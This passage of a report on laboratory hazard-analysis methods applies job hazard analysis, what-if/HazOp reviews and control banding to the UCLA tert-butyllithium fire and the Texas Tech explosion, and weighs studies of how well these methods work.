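| UC Irvine | Above 20 mL in one passage, from 50 mL in another | Let nitrogen pressure fill the syringe, up to 100 mL |
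| Mitra and West | Above 50 mL | Disposable plastic is preferable to glass |

Sangji was drawing about 53 mL at a time, which is above every cannula threshold in the table, so any of these sources would have given her a reason to reconsider using a syringe.

They would have been less help with other choices. UCLA warns that gas pressure can blow the plunger out of the syringe, and advises using the gas only to equalise the pressure in the bottle. UC Irvine drew on the same Sigma-Aldrich bulletins, but recommends filling the syringe by gas pressure and pointing it towards the back of the hood in case the plunger flies out. Chemists also disagree about plastic syringes. Despite the drawbacks of the plastic syringe Sangji used, Mitra and West prefer plastic because they found that plungers came out of glass syringes more often. A careful novice could therefore have found published support for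 using a plastic syringe, though not for such a large volume.

Using a small syringe repeatedly would make any spill smaller, but transferring 159.5 mL would take eight fills of a 20 mL syringe. If Hurley's estimate of one stiff plunger in every 20 transfers applied independently to each fill, the chance of at least one stiff plunger would be about one in three. A cannula avoids this problem because it has no plunger.

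### What each control would have changed

Even with every control in the reconstruction in place, the chemist would still be handling a liquid that ignites in air. Only a different reagent could remove that hazard. The Grignard reagent that Sangji might have used instead would have been a partial solution. UCLA lists Grignard reagents as pyrophoric too, though it singles out tert-butyllithium as "VERY pyrophoric". Sigma-Aldrich now promotes butyllithium formulations that it describes as non-pyrophoric. If that description is accurate, they would remove the danger of spontaneous ignition from some reactions.

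A cannula would have prevented this accident. The liquid could still have escaped through a leaking seal or loose needle, but the chemist would not have been holding an open-ended syringe barrel full of it. Clamping the bottle would have freed a hand but would not have made the plunger less likely to come out. Making less product would have limited the fuel, and the October quantity would have required filling the syringe only once.

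The other controls would have worked only after the fire started. A fire-resistant coat might have given Sangji time to reach the shower. UCLA calls for a shower within ten seconds' travel, but the room already had one, and Sangji ran the other way. She needed practice reaching it or someone to direct her there.

Kent State University's *Safe Use of Pyrophoric/Water Reactive Materials* calls for two people, under direct supervision, for every such transfer. The second person also needs to know the plan. Sacramento State's *Pyrophoric Transfers* (2024) tells researchers to inform their co-workers and decide how to deal with a spill before they start. If Sangji had done this, the colleague who came to her aid might have sent her straight to the shower.

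### What a novice could miss

The American Chemical Society acknowledges that an analyst who misses a step will also miss its hazards. This matters less for the UCLA transfer than for many experiments, because chemists had been moving such liquids between vessels for years and the supplier had published the steps. An experiment with an unexpected result is harder to analyse. The Texas Tech students may not have expected lumps, so they might not have listed "break up the lumps" as a step.

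The analyst must recognise the hazards as well as know the steps. Sangji would have seen from the label that tert-butyllithium ignites in air, but she had performed the reaction only once, successfully, and may never have seen a plunger stick. If she had completed the form alone, she might have listed gloves and goggles but still chosen to use the syringe.

The supervisor is meant to catch such omissions before signing, but that might not have happened in Patrick Harran's group, which relied more on handed-down technique than on the supplier's bulletin. A review by someone from another group, or a rule that the analyst must compare each step with the bulletin, would have been a better safeguard. Either could have revealed the short needle, the overfilled syringe and the unclamped bottle.

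The analysis also has to change with the work. The University of Illinois asks users to review it when the procedure, tools, materials or environment change, when someone new does the job, and after a near miss. The list does not mention quantity, so a researcher who repeats a reaction with the same reagents and the same kind of syringe, but three times the volume, could honestly think nothing on it applies.

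### How many hazards written analyses find

The best available numbers come from construction. *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects* (Carter and Smith, 2006) compares the hazards in each method statement from three British projects with those its writers should have identified from existing knowledge. A method statement describes how workers will carry out a task and control its hazards, so it resembles a JHA.

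| Project | Highest share of hazards identified |
|---|---|
| Nuclear industry | 89.9 per cent |
| Railway | 72.8 per cent |
| Railway and general construction | 66.5 per cent |

At most 6.7 per cent of the statements on these projects identified every hazard. Albert, Hallowell and Kleiner (2014, in the American Society of Safety Engineers' *Journal of Safety, Health & Environmental Research*) describe the tasks as relatively standard, such as concrete work and bricklaying. They also point out that an incomplete analysis can make workers feel safer than they are, because it suggests that someone has dealt with the dangers.

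These figures may overstate how well the method would work in research. Carter and Smith could measure omissions because experts already knew the hazards of the work. A chemist making a new compound has no list of known hazards to check against, and nobody can count the hazards that are still unknown. But building sites change from day to day and several crews may work side by side, which could make their hazards harder to foresee than those of a single transfer in a fume hood.

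Workers on site miss many hazards too. *Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers* cites studies in which they failed to recognise more than 40 per cent of hazards in the United States, up to 57 per cent in Australia and up to 33 per cent in Britain. The British figure is close to the worst result in Carter and Smith's study and may come from it. The other two figures measure how well people recognise hazards, not the quality of written analyses, but they suggest that an analysis written by workers may still be incomplete.

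Many construction companies do not involve workers in writing the job hazard analysis (JHA). For *Obstacles and Solutions to Implementing Job Hazard Analysis in Construction*, Memarian, Brooks and Le (2022) collected 30 sample JHA documents from contractors and online sources. Managers had filled in 83 per cent of these before giving them to the crew. Only 27 per cent contained instructions for conducting the analysis, and 20 per cent had a matrix for rating risk.

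Memarian and colleagues also interviewed 23 people from 17 American construction companies, most of them safety managers or directors. They said that crews often "pencil whipped" the forms, or filled them in without absorbing the content, and that managers who were rarely on site wrote analyses that did not match the work. The researchers chose the companies through their own contacts and interviewed no ordinary workers, so the study cannot show how common these problems are. It also did not count the hazards that the documents missed.

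A university could easily repeat this mistake by having its safety office write one JHA for all work with pyrophoric liquids. The form would probably mention lab coats and showers, but its author would not know that a particular researcher planned to draw 53 mL into a 60 mL syringe. Under the American Chemical Society's division of labour, the researcher writes the JHA and the supervisor comments on it, so someone with more experience at least sees the actual plan.

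No published study appears to have counted the hazards that JHAs find or miss in academic chemistry. The closest work, *Performing Hazard Analyses and Setting Triggers for Reevaluation in Lab-Scale Chemical Reactions* (Mattox, Pham and colleagues, 2023), describes the form used for laboratory-scale reactions at the Molecular Foundry, a US Department of Energy research facility, but does not include such a count. Hatt (2023) reports that hundreds of researchers, many of them students, come to work in the Foundry's chemistry laboratories each year, and that some attempt reactions with little precedent in the literature.

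As their title indicates, Mattox and colleagues combine hazard analysis with triggers for re-evaluating it. Such a trigger could have been simple at UCLA. If Sangji and Hurley had analysed the October reaction and agreed to look at it again before any transfer that needed more than one syringe fill, Sangji would have had to consult Hurley again before the December transfer.

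## What-if analysis and HazOp, applied to the Texas Tech scale-up

When a trigger prompts people to re-evaluate a plan, they still have to think of the right questions. In what-if analysis, reviewers come up with these questions through structured brainstorming. Hazard and operability analysis (HazOp) adds a fixed set of words, such as "more" and "no", so that the questions depend less on what the reviewers remember.

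### How a review runs

One person can do a what-if analysis of a simple task, but the American Chemical Society recommends a team for complex work. The team should include people who have designed, operated or serviced similar equipment, and colleagues who have done the experiment before. Newcomers are also useful because they may question things that the others no longer notice. The Society accepts that in many laboratories the team will be the one or two people who designed the experiment, so the two students who made the explosive at Texas Tech would have counted as a team.

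The team first decides which equipment and steps to cover. Reviewers often leave out maintenance to save time, although the guide suggests including it where a mistake could be dangerous. The researcher then gives the team the chemical properties, pressures, flow rates, running times and a detailed equipment diagram before the meeting.

The type of picture can affect which questions people ask. The guide shows a schematic of a solvent-drying apparatus and a drawing of a rotary evaporator, which removes solvent under vacuum. It suggests that the drawing is more likely than the schematic to make readers think of a badly connected water hose flooding the floors below.

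The meeting itself has five stages:

1. The researcher who knows the procedure best explains a step, using the diagram.
2. The others ask what-if questions about it. They cover human error, the loss of power or ventilation, broken equipment and contact with the chemicals, and they also ask what happens if everything goes to plan.
3. The team answers each question and judges the probability and the consequences.
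4. A note taker records a recommendation if the team finds the risk unacceptable, or "no action" if it does not.
5. After the last step of the experiment, the team ranks its recommendations and gives each one to a named person.

Unless a remedy is obvious, the team notes that something has to change and moves on. Otherwise it could spend the whole meeting solving an early problem and never reach the later steps. Arguments about how much safety is enough also take time, so the guide suggests agreeing beforehand which dangers need an engineering control. It quotes Trevor Kletz, a safety specialist from the petrochemical industry, on the fact that people who know what to do, and want to do it, still sometimes forget. More training or punishment does not help, so the work has to be changed to make forgetting harder or less damaging.

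### The hotplate example

One of the guide's completed examples covers heating a flammable liquid on a stirring hotplate. The table shows three of its entries, slightly reworded. The flash point is the temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapour to ignite.

| What if? | Answer | Probability | Consequences | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses the hotplate on an unventilated bench | Flammable vapour builds up and reaches a source of ignition | High | Extensive damage, lost time and costs | Use a fume hood |
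| The hotplate malfunctions and supplies too much heat | The liquid heats above its flash point | Moderate | Fire, damage, injuries | Connect the hotplate to a temperature sensor that controls it |
| The stirring stops | Part of the liquid overheats | Very high | The vessel fails, fire | As above |

A novice would be most likely to miss the last entry, because a stopped stirrer sounds like a nuisance rather than a fire hazard. A what-if question can also have several answers. For example, too much heat could make the reaction unstable as well as ignite the liquid, so the guide separately recommends checking the temperature regularly and not leaving the reaction unattended.

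The probability column is ambiguous. In one passage of the guide it means the likelihood of the what-if situation, and in another it means the likelihood of the answer. "Very high" is a reasonable rating for the chance of overheating once the stirring has stopped, but it would be alarming as a rating for the chance that a stirrer stops. A team should decide which meaning to use before it fills in the form.

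### Guide words

HazOp makes the search for failures more systematic than a free discussion, in which people ask about the failures that occur to them. According to *Applying a semi-quantitative risk assessment on petroleum production unit*, the British company Imperial Chemical Industries created the method in the 1970s, and it became standard after an explosion at a British plant killed 28 people.

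Reviewers combine each parameter of a process, such as temperature, with each guide word, such as "more". Those two together give the question "What if it gets too hot?" The American Chemical Society reprints David Leggett's matrix of these combinations, which has 13 parameters and seven guide words. The table shows part of the matrix.

| Parameter | More | Less | No | Other than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
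| Quantity | Too much added | Too little added | None added | – |
| Time | Too long or too late | Too short or too soon | Missed hold time | Wrong time |
| Agitation | Mixing too fast | Mixing too slow | No mixing | Loss of agitator control |
| Protective equipment | – | Insufficient | Not used | Incorrect, such as the wrong glove |

A team can add these questions to an ordinary what-if analysis or do a separate HazOp. The matrix covers only the parameters its author thought of. It has no row for friction or impact, for example. "Agitation" comes closest, but mixing a liquid too fast is a different problem from grinding an explosive with a pestle. A laboratory that makes explosives would have to add its own rows.

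### A reconstructed review of the 10 g batch

Nobody at Texas Tech carried out such a review. The table below is a reconstruction, written with knowledge of the accident. It compares the plan with the students' earlier batches of 50 to 300 mg. "Probability" refers to the situation in the second column.

| Guide word | What if? | Answer | Probability | Consequences | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
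| More quantity | The batch is about 10 g | An explosion releases far more energy, and nobody knows whether wetting protects this much material | Certain, because it is the plan | Permanent injury or death | Make less; ask a PI |
| Less solvent | The hexane evaporates or does not soak into the lumps | The pestle rubs against dry explosive | High in an open mortar | As above | Leave the lumps alone until a PI has seen them |
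| More time | Someone comes back and stirs the sample again | More friction, and less hexane than before | Moderate | As above | Decide beforehand when handling ends |
| No protective equipment | Someone handles the sample without goggles | Fragments reach the eyes | High, because students decide for themselves | Loss of sight | Install a blast shield; require goggles throughout |

The first recommendation, a smaller batch, would have helped most because it would have reduced the harm from every other failure in the table. The last recommendation, a blast shield, follows Kletz's reasoning, since it would have stayed in place after Preston Brown took off his goggles, thinking he had finished.

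The guide has a similar example about entering an empty laboratory without eye protection. An over-pressurised container can explode long after the person who filled it has left, so the guide recommends wearing eye protection even when no work seems to be in progress. The explosive in Brown's mortar was also still dangerous after he stopped working on it.

HazOp looks for deviations from the intended process, so the choice of baseline matters. The students intended to make 10 g. If they had entered that as the normal quantity, "more" would have meant a mistake that produced over 10 g, like the unit error that had led another student to make 30 g. They could have worked through the whole matrix without questioning the 10 g itself.

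The reviewers can avoid this by comparing the plan with the last batch, as change control requires, or by asking what happens if everything goes as intended. Two incidents in the guide show why this is necessary, because both could have happened even if the plan was carried out without a mistake. In one, someone moved a plastic drying column to a gas system with a much higher pressure. In the other, someone replaced a non-flammable hydrogen mixture with pure hydrogen, and an explosion followed.

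### How much material the tests needed

A reviewer could also have asked why the students needed 10 g. The CSB's figures for calorimetry, thermal gravimetric analysis and the drop hammer, with the higher figure for each drop, give:

Material needed = 2 mg + 20 mg + (number of drops × 20 mg)

The CSB does not specify how many drops the students needed, so the numbers of drops in the table are assumptions.

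| Assumed number of drops | Material needed | 10 g as a multiple of the need |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 222 mg | 45 |
| 20 | 422 mg | 24 |
| 50 | 1,022 mg | 10 |

The students would have needed almost 500 drops to use up 10 g. This calculation leaves out the solubility studies, for which the first-year student took about half the batch. But assuming 20 drops for the other tests, the 5 g Brown kept was about 12 times what he needed for them.

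The students could have addressed much of their concern about differences between batches by making five 100 mg batches and using 2 mg of each for calorimetry. Including 20 drops of the hammer, the tests would have used 430 mg. Matching calorimetry results would not have proved that the batches were identical, and five syntheses would have meant five chances of an accident. But the largest possible explosion would have been far smaller, as long as the students kept the batches apart.

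### The problem of hindsight

The reconstruction makes the method look better than it would have in December 2009, because all four of its questions are about things that went wrong. A real team would have asked many more questions, mostly about things that never happened, and might have spent much of its time on the toxicity of nickel and hydrazine.

A fairer analysis keeps only the entries that someone could have written beforehand. The quantity qualifies because the students knew how much they planned to make and had tested only small wet samples, and Brown had seen a PI treat 30 g of explosive as an urgent problem. The missing goggles also qualify, since people in the laboratory often worked without them. A chemist would also know that hexane evaporates quickly.

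The students saw the lumps only after the synthesis, so a review beforehand would not have covered them. They would have needed a second review at that point. The probability ratings are also doubtful, given how much the students trusted the hexane. The entry on quantity is more reliable, because the quantity was part of the plan and nobody had to estimate its probability.

Hindsight can also affect research on these methods. *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods* used 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank. The researchers decided which of the contributing factors HazOp and three other methods would have identified. The total validity was 0.55, or roughly 55 per cent of the factors. The researchers already knew what had happened, which probably made the factors seem easier to foresee, so teams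 working in advance might do worse.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) used a design with less of this problem. Two hospital teams drew on their own knowledge to list what could go wrong in the use of two antibiotics. They used failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part of a process can fail. The researchers compared the lists with the hospitals' incident database only after the teams had made them.

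Of 22 relevant incidents over three years, 13 were of types the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses. Applying the guide word "no" to the dose would have produced the question "What if the patient gets none?" This is also easy to see in hindsight, but a HazOp team would have used "no" anyway because it is a standard guide word. The database was probably incomplete, so the true share of foreseen failures could be higher or lower.

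### What different teams find

The American Chemical Society acknowledges that a what-if analysis depends on having people with the expertise to ask the right questions, but says other methods have the same limitation. Studies in which several teams examine the same process support this claim and also show how much a single team can miss.

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, compared two methods at a London service for patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. They formed two groups of five people with the same mix of jobs. One group used the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), a form of what-if analysis with prompts, and the other used a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis. Both groups worked on the same day with the same facilitators and the same breakdown of the service into tasks.

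| | Structured what-if | Failure mode and effects analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 hours | 6 hours, including lunch |
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Also found by the other group | 17 | 16 |
| Partly found by the other group | 11 | 14 |
| Not found by the other group | 33 | 42 |

Potts and colleagues estimated from the small overlap that about 190 risks might exist. The two groups together found roughly 110, counting partial matches as half, so they may have missed about 80. The estimate assumes that all risks are equally easy to find. If both groups tended to notice the obvious ones, the true total would be higher.

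The what-if group missed serious risks as well as trivial ones. Of the 12 risks that the other group gave its highest rating and marked for further analysis, the what-if group found five in part and none in full. The what-if group also had much less time and different members, so the study cannot show how much of the difference was due to the method.

Both groups largely missed communication problems between the service and family doctors, which earlier investigations had identified as a serious danger. The task breakdown covered only work under the service's direct control. A review at Texas Tech could have failed in the same way if its scope had begun with the finished powder, because nobody would have discussed the size of the batch.

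The study also shows that topics postponed during a meeting can be lost. The failure mode group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, set the subject aside because it did not fit the method, and left it out of the results. A team that postpones its solutions therefore needs a written list of open items, which the leader should review before the meeting ends.

Experienced analysts have agreed better on the main dangers. In *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002), seven European teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant using various methods, including HazOp and SWIFT. The accident scenarios they selected differed substantially in detail, but every team found the most important ones. The teams worked from the same documents, had a site visit and were studying a known type of plant. A chemist making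 a new compound does not have these advantages.

The teams agreed much less on probability. Six of them estimated how often the connection between an ammonia truck and its unloading arm would break or disconnect. The lowest estimate was 0.00000015 times a year and the highest was 0.0037, about 25,000 times as high. Even so, these teams mostly agreed on which scenarios were the most and least likely. Since professional analysts differed this much about a common piece of equipment, two students' estimate of how reliably hexane protects a new explosive deserves little weight.

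The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, reports closer agreement. It had pairs of equivalent expert teams do HazOps on the same units at several sites, and their findings overlapped by 80 per cent. The figure is the consultancy's own and applies to reviews done under good conditions. It warns that inaccurate procedures, poor diagrams or a missing expert greatly increase the chance of overlooking an accident scenario. A research group trying something new is likely to have at least one of these problems.

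In *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, a Finnish dissertation of 1985, Suokas had analysts study the same objects independently, using HazOp and a method called work safety analysis. He attributed many of the omissions to the way analysts search for hazards with these methods, which resembles following rules of thumb more than running an algorithm. Reviewers can use guide words to decide where to look, but they still have to recognise a cause or consequence themselves.

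A review of the Texas Tech batch would therefore have been more likely to question the quantity than to predict dry patches inside the lumps. That would have been enough to prevent the worst injuries, because a small batch limits the harm from unforeseen failures. A reviewer from outside the group would have improved the chances further. In the London study, the second group added dozens of risks to the first group's list.

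### The time a review takes

Research groups can reasonably object that they do not have time for these analyses. *Applying a semi-quantitative risk assessment on petroleum production unit* describes HazOp as meticulous, time-consuming and unwarranted for some systems. Leggett's matrix has more than 60 entries, so a team that spent two minutes on each would need over two hours for a single step of an experiment. Even in the London study, nine of the ten participants wanted more time. A student who tries a new reaction every week could not hold such a meeting for each one.

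Most experiments do not need a HazOp. *Process Safety Considerations in the Design and Scale-Up of Chemical Looping Processes* recommends what-if analysis as a general tool for the design stage and lists HazOp among the methods for more detailed engineering. Reviewers doing a HazOp can skip parameters that do not apply, such as the flow rate of a powder in a mortar. For everyday decisions, the American Chemical Society gives examples with a single question, which one person can answer in a few minutes.

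The 10 g batch would have needed more thought than that, but a short conversation about the quantity with Brandon Weeks, one of the two PIs, would probably have been enough to stop the plan.

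## Control banding and chemical safety levels

A research group that cannot review every experiment in detail needs a quick way to identify the few that warrant a detailed review, such as the 10 g batch. Control banding does this by sorting work into a few hazard levels, each with fixed controls. It requires no measurements or probability estimates.

### How bands replaced measurements

The traditional way to protect workers from a chemical is to measure its concentration in the air and compare that with an exposure limit. This works only for substances that have a limit. Occupational Health & Safety's *Have an Opinion about Control Banding?* (2008) puts the number of limits at roughly 1,000, far fewer than the number of chemicals in commerce. *Qualitative Risk Characterization and Management of Occupational Hazards* (2009), from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health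 (NIOSH), traces how control banding developed in response to this shortage.

Some of the earliest control banding schemes were for laboratories. Britain's Royal Society of Chemistry combined standard hazard phrases with a simple estimate of exposure to suggest controls, and industry then adopted the approach. Drug companies sorted their new compounds, which had no exposure limits, into five categories, borrowing from the biosafety levels for work with microbes.

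The best-known scheme is COSHH Essentials, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published in 1999 to give small firms direct instructions. It is named after the regulations on the Control of Substances Hazardous to Health. HSE had wanted to know why small firms were not following its rules on hazardous substances, so its interviewers telephoned 1,000 chemical users and 150 trade union safety representatives. Only 35 per cent had heard of the rules, and 19 per cent truly understood exposure limits.

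These schemes are based on the idea that workers may meet many chemicals, but there are only a few basic ways to protect them. A user of COSHH Essentials looks up the hazard phrases on the supplier's data sheet, and these phrases place the substance in one of five bands. Each of the first four bands has a target range for the substance's concentration in air. The user then enters the quantity and how readily the substance evaporates or forms dust. HSE has already predicted the concentration that each combination of these two factors would produce under different controls.

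The table shows the predictions for a volatile liquid, in parts per million (ppm). If the liquid is "toxic by inhalation", the target is 0.5 to 5 ppm.

| Control | Millilitres in use | Litres in use |
|---|---|---|
| General ventilation | 5–50 ppm | 50–500 ppm |
| Local exhaust, which draws vapour away at its source | 0.5–5 ppm | 5–50 ppm |
| Containment | 0.05–0.5 ppm | 0.5–5 ppm |

Local exhaust is therefore enough for millilitres but not for litres, which need containment. For the most dangerous substances, including those that may cause cancer, the instruction is to consult a specialist whatever the quantity.

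COSHH Essentials would have been little help at UCLA or Texas Tech, because none of the hazard phrases it uses to sort chemicals concerns fire or explosion. It also allows a lower level of control for tasks shorter than 30 minutes. That may be reasonable for a vapour that harms people through prolonged exposure, but not for a liquid that ignites as soon as it escapes.

### The four chemical safety levels

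The American Chemical Society's chemical safety levels cover physical hazards as well as poisoning. A 1999 article, included in a resource list from DCHAS (2016), had already proposed such levels for microbiological and biomedical laboratories. The table condenses the version that the Society's task force preferred.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Consumer products | Dilute acids, simple alcohols | Flammable solvents, toxic chemicals, milligrams of pyrophoric material | Explosives, pyrophoric or highly toxic materials, novel hazards |
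| Training | Follow labels and signs | General laboratory safety | Specific to the laboratory | Experienced people must accompany anyone who enters |
| Supervision | Leader knows what work is under way | Constant, or restrictions on working alone | A peer present, or restrictions on working alone | A peer present |
| Planning | Plan for the process; no other chemicals | Written procedure | Written procedure with peer review | Written procedure with review by the supervisor |
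| Protective clothing | Covered legs and feet | Eye protection and gloves as well | Lab coat as well | Flame-resistant coat as well |
| Emergency response | Institution's usual protocol | People who know what happened inform responders | May include making the work safe while leaving | Specific plan made beforehand |

The user finds the column that matches the hazards, checks it against the chemicals, and reads down for the controls. The planning row depends on the particular process, but the clothing row depends on the room, and the training row on the most hazardous work anywhere in the research group. One reaction with a pyrophoric liquid could affect who may enter the laboratory, while a colleague's harmless experiment would still need only a simple plan.

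Safety staff, the department and the laboratory supervisor are supposed to choose the level together, but the supervisor makes the final decision. An institution can depart from the listed controls for local reasons if it records why.

### Banding the two accidents

The American Chemical Society places all work with explosives and potentially explosive compounds at level 4, which includes the Texas Tech synthesis. Including potentially explosive compounds matters because a new compound has no supplier's label warning of the danger.

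Level 4 would have required Weeks or Hope-Weeks to review a written procedure, which would probably have revealed the plan to make 10 g. It would also have required eye protection for everyone in the room, so Brown would have had to keep his goggles on after finishing a task. Having a peer present would have made less difference, because the two students had agreed on the larger batch together.

But Brown's usual milligram batches would also have been at level 4, the highest level, so scaling up by a factor of 100 could not have raised the level. Under the Society's written definition of level 4, PIs and laboratory managers are to set an upper limit on the quantity of high-hazard materials, which partly makes up for this. The 50 mg limit that the Texas Tech groups adopted after the explosion is an example of such a limit.

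The UCLA transfer is harder to place because the guide has two standards. The main table allows only milligram quantities of pyrophoric material at level 3. A millilitre of Sangji's solution contained about 108 mg of tert-butyllithium, so anything beyond a few millilitres would be level 4. The written definitions allow "limited quantities" at level 3 if EHS approves, and reserve level 4 for frequent use of "larger quantities". They give two examples of a larger quantity: more than 5 g of a pyrophoric material, or 150 mL of 2 molar tert-butyllithium. The mass in that volume follows from the compound's molar mass, 64.06 g/mol:

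0.150 L × 2 mol/L × 64.06 g/mol ≈ 19 g

The two examples therefore differ almost fourfold. The next table applies each threshold to Sangji's reactions but does not yet account for whether her use was frequent.

| Threshold for level 4 | October: 53.79 mL, 5.8 g | December: 159.5 mL, 17.3 g |
|---|---|---|
| More than milligrams | Level 4 | Level 4 |
| More than 5 g | Level 4 | Level 4 |
| 150 mL, by volume | Level 3 | Level 4 |
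| 19 g, the mass in the 150 mL example | Level 3 | Level 3 |

The December reaction was over the limit by volume but slightly under it by mass, because her solution was more dilute than the one in the example. A group could use the same sentence of the guide to justify either result.

The word "frequent" is more debatable, since Sangji had run the reaction only once before. Her work could still be level 4, because the definition also covers high-hazard materials that could create an immediate danger to life in a foreseeable accident, and a tert-butyllithium fire is foreseeable.

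The thresholds also fit poorly with the practical advice on handling these liquids. At the concentration Sangji used, 5 g is about 46 mL of solution. Several universities recommend switching from a syringe to a cannula at 10 or 20 mL, so a chemist could need different equipment while the work was still at level 3.

A strict threshold also has drawbacks. If every transfer of more than a few millilitres were level 4, some organic chemistry groups would work at that level nearly all the time. Their researchers would face daily self-inspections and restricted entry, and might come to see level 4 as routine. A higher threshold would reserve level 4 for unusual work, but the example threshold of 19 g is too high for a liquid that can kill someone when a single syringe spills.

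### What the level would have changed at UCLA

| | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Coat | Ordinary lab coat | Flame-resistant coat |
| Review of the written procedure | By a peer | By Patrick Harran |
| Company | A peer, or restrictions on working alone | A peer; an experienced person to accompany her |
| EHS approval | Required by the written definition for limited quantities | Not specified |

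Level 4 offers better protection once a fire starts, and an experienced companion might have noticed the nearly full syringe. But the supervisor reviews level 4 work, and Harran considered the quantity reasonable when he learned of it. A level 3 review could have included a peer and someone from EHS. A laboratory could easily add outside review to the level 4 controls, which the guide allows.

A rule requiring a peer to be present might have made no difference in Sangji's case. The guide adopts the National Research Council's definition of "alone" as out of sight and hearing of another person for more than a few minutes. Weifeng Chen was close enough to reach Sangji and wrap his coat around her, so she may not have counted as alone. But no one who knew how to do the transfer was watching her do it.

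The guide also contains a simpler pair of tables that group chemicals into levels by flashpoint, reactivity and toxicity. These tables put pyrophoric materials at level 4 in any quantity and require people to practise before using "live materials". Practice might have shown how awkward the short needle and unclamped bottle were at UCLA. The task force's preferred table doesn't require practice, so a laboratory that chose it would have to add that requirement itself.

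Neither set of tables covers needle length or how full a syringe may be. The list for level 4 is much the same whether the danger is a burning liquid, a toxic gas or an explosive powder, so someone still has to examine the actual procedure.

### Routine work and procedure drift

The Society recommends banding for laboratories whose processes and reactions are well established. Non-routine and highly hazardous activities need a more rigorous method, such as a job hazard analysis or what-if analysis. A level 4 rating is therefore best treated as a reason to start one of those analyses, much as a user of COSHH Essentials whose work falls in the highest band should consult a specialist. A group that stops after issuing flame-resistant coats is using banding for work that needs a more rigorous method.

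A correct level can become out of date. The Society warns of "procedure drift", in which small changes gradually move the work out of its assigned level. It recommends reviewing the banding plan every year, and reviewing the levels of individual laboratories regularly and whenever the research process changes.

An annual review would have been too infrequent to catch the increase in scale before either accident. Sangji tripled the scale of her reaction in ten weeks, and the Texas Tech students went from milligrams to 10 g of the nickel compound in about a month. A fixed limit in grams or millilitres could have prompted a review before the larger runs.

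The numbering can also confuse people, because level 4 is the most dangerous in the Society's scheme, as it is in biosafety, while class 1 is the most dangerous in the international system for labelling chemicals. Firefighters may interpret a laboratory's sign differently from the people who work there, so the Society wants each institution to explain its levels in a written plan.

### How often banding tools are wrong

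Most tests of control banding have covered schemes for inhaled substances, especially COSHH Essentials. Jones and Nicas (2006), in *Evaluation of COSHH Essentials for Vapor Degreasing and Bag Filling Operations*, examined two industrial jobs, cleaning parts with solvent vapour and filling bags. They counted an under-control error when measured exposure exceeded the recommended range despite local exhaust, and an over-control error when exposure was acceptable without it.

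Safety+Health's *Adding to the risk management toolbox* describes a study that compared a banding model with the judgement of a certified industrial hygienist and with assessments from the participants' worksites. The model agreed with them 65 per cent of the time and probably recommended too much control in 71 per cent of the disagreements. The table shows these results as shares of all cases. It also includes a French scheme for ranking chemical risks. The figures for that scheme and Jones and Nicas's error rates both come from NIOSH.

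| Test | Compared with | Too little control, or risk underestimated | Too much control, or risk overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vapour degreasing, 163 cases with local exhaust | Measured exposure | 96 per cent | – |
| Bag filling, 49 cases with local exhaust | Measured exposure | 55 per cent | – |
| Banding model at worksites | Professional and worksite judgement | At most about 10 per cent | About 25 per cent |
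| French ranking scheme | Its own internal validation | 1 per cent | 19 per cent |

NIOSH does not give over-control rates for the degreasing and bag-filling cases, so the dashes do not mean zero. The under-control rates are alarming, but they are not all evidence against the sorting method, because some of the exhaust systems may have worked badly. Either way, workers breathed in too much even though they had the kind of control that the scheme might recommend. Jones and Nicas concluded that employers need to check how well the ventilation they install works.

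The lower error rates come from weaker tests, which measure agreement with a hygienist who may be wrong. *Occupational hygiene risk assessment at light speed* (Kayser, Turczynowicz and Gaskin, 2025) cites research in which subjective professional judgements of exposure were no better than chance and tended to be too low. Standard checklists and models significantly improved those judgements. A scheme that disagrees with an expert may therefore be correct.

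A German study was more favourable to COSHH Essentials. Researchers at the federal institute for occupational safety compared its predictions with 958 measurements, and most exposures fell within the predicted ranges. The exceptions included carpentry workshops, the use of adhesives, and kilogram quantities of powder under local exhaust. The researchers had very little data on millilitre quantities, the amounts most research chemists handle.

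*Review and Improvement of Chemical Hazard Risk Management of Korean Occupational Safety* reports the opposite error in Korea, where estimated exposure was higher than actual exposure in every band. Overestimating exposure is safer than underestimating it, but actual exposure did not rise from one band to the next, so an employer could not use the bands to decide which jobs to deal with first.

Tests of control banding on materials without official limits better reflect the situation in a research laboratory. According to *25 years of research and regulation*, NIOSH tried six banding methods on six nanomaterials and found that the methods seemed cautious enough, but wanted more data before calling them valid.

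Hans Kromhout, a critic of COSHH Essentials whom NIOSH quotes, argued that employers should measure exposure before choosing controls. He estimated that exposure could vary more than 3,000-fold between eight-hour shifts, and called saving the cost of measurement "penny wise but pound foolish". Topping, defending the scheme, replied that measuring on the scale Kromhout wanted would be impossibly expensive and that small firms needed some kind of help. In a survey of 500 buyers of the scheme, three-quarters trusted it enough to act on its advice. This shows that the scheme was usable, but also that errors in its advice would affect real workplaces.

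None of these studies tested the American Chemical Society's chemical safety levels, or whether any band predicts fires and explosions. But they support using a band to decide where to look more closely, as long as someone then checks that the controls work.

### What universities changed

Virginia Tech's *Chemical Control Banding Methodology* follows the Society's 2013 edition with some changes, so a few of its differences from the 2015 guide may come from the earlier edition. At level 4, Virginia Tech requires the supervisor to approve the written procedure, while the 2015 guide requires only a review. Virginia Tech also prohibits working alone at that level and lists a potential detonation among the level 4 hazards.

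A one-word difference between the 2015 guide and Virginia Tech's wording could affect the choice of level. In the 2015 guide, level 4 includes severe hazards from chemicals or processes "with well-established procedures", while Virginia Tech has "without". A dangerous transfer therefore stays at level 4 under the 2015 wording, even if the group knows it well. Under Virginia Tech's wording, a group that trusts its usual technique might argue for level 3, although pyrophoric materials are still on the list of level 4 chemicals.

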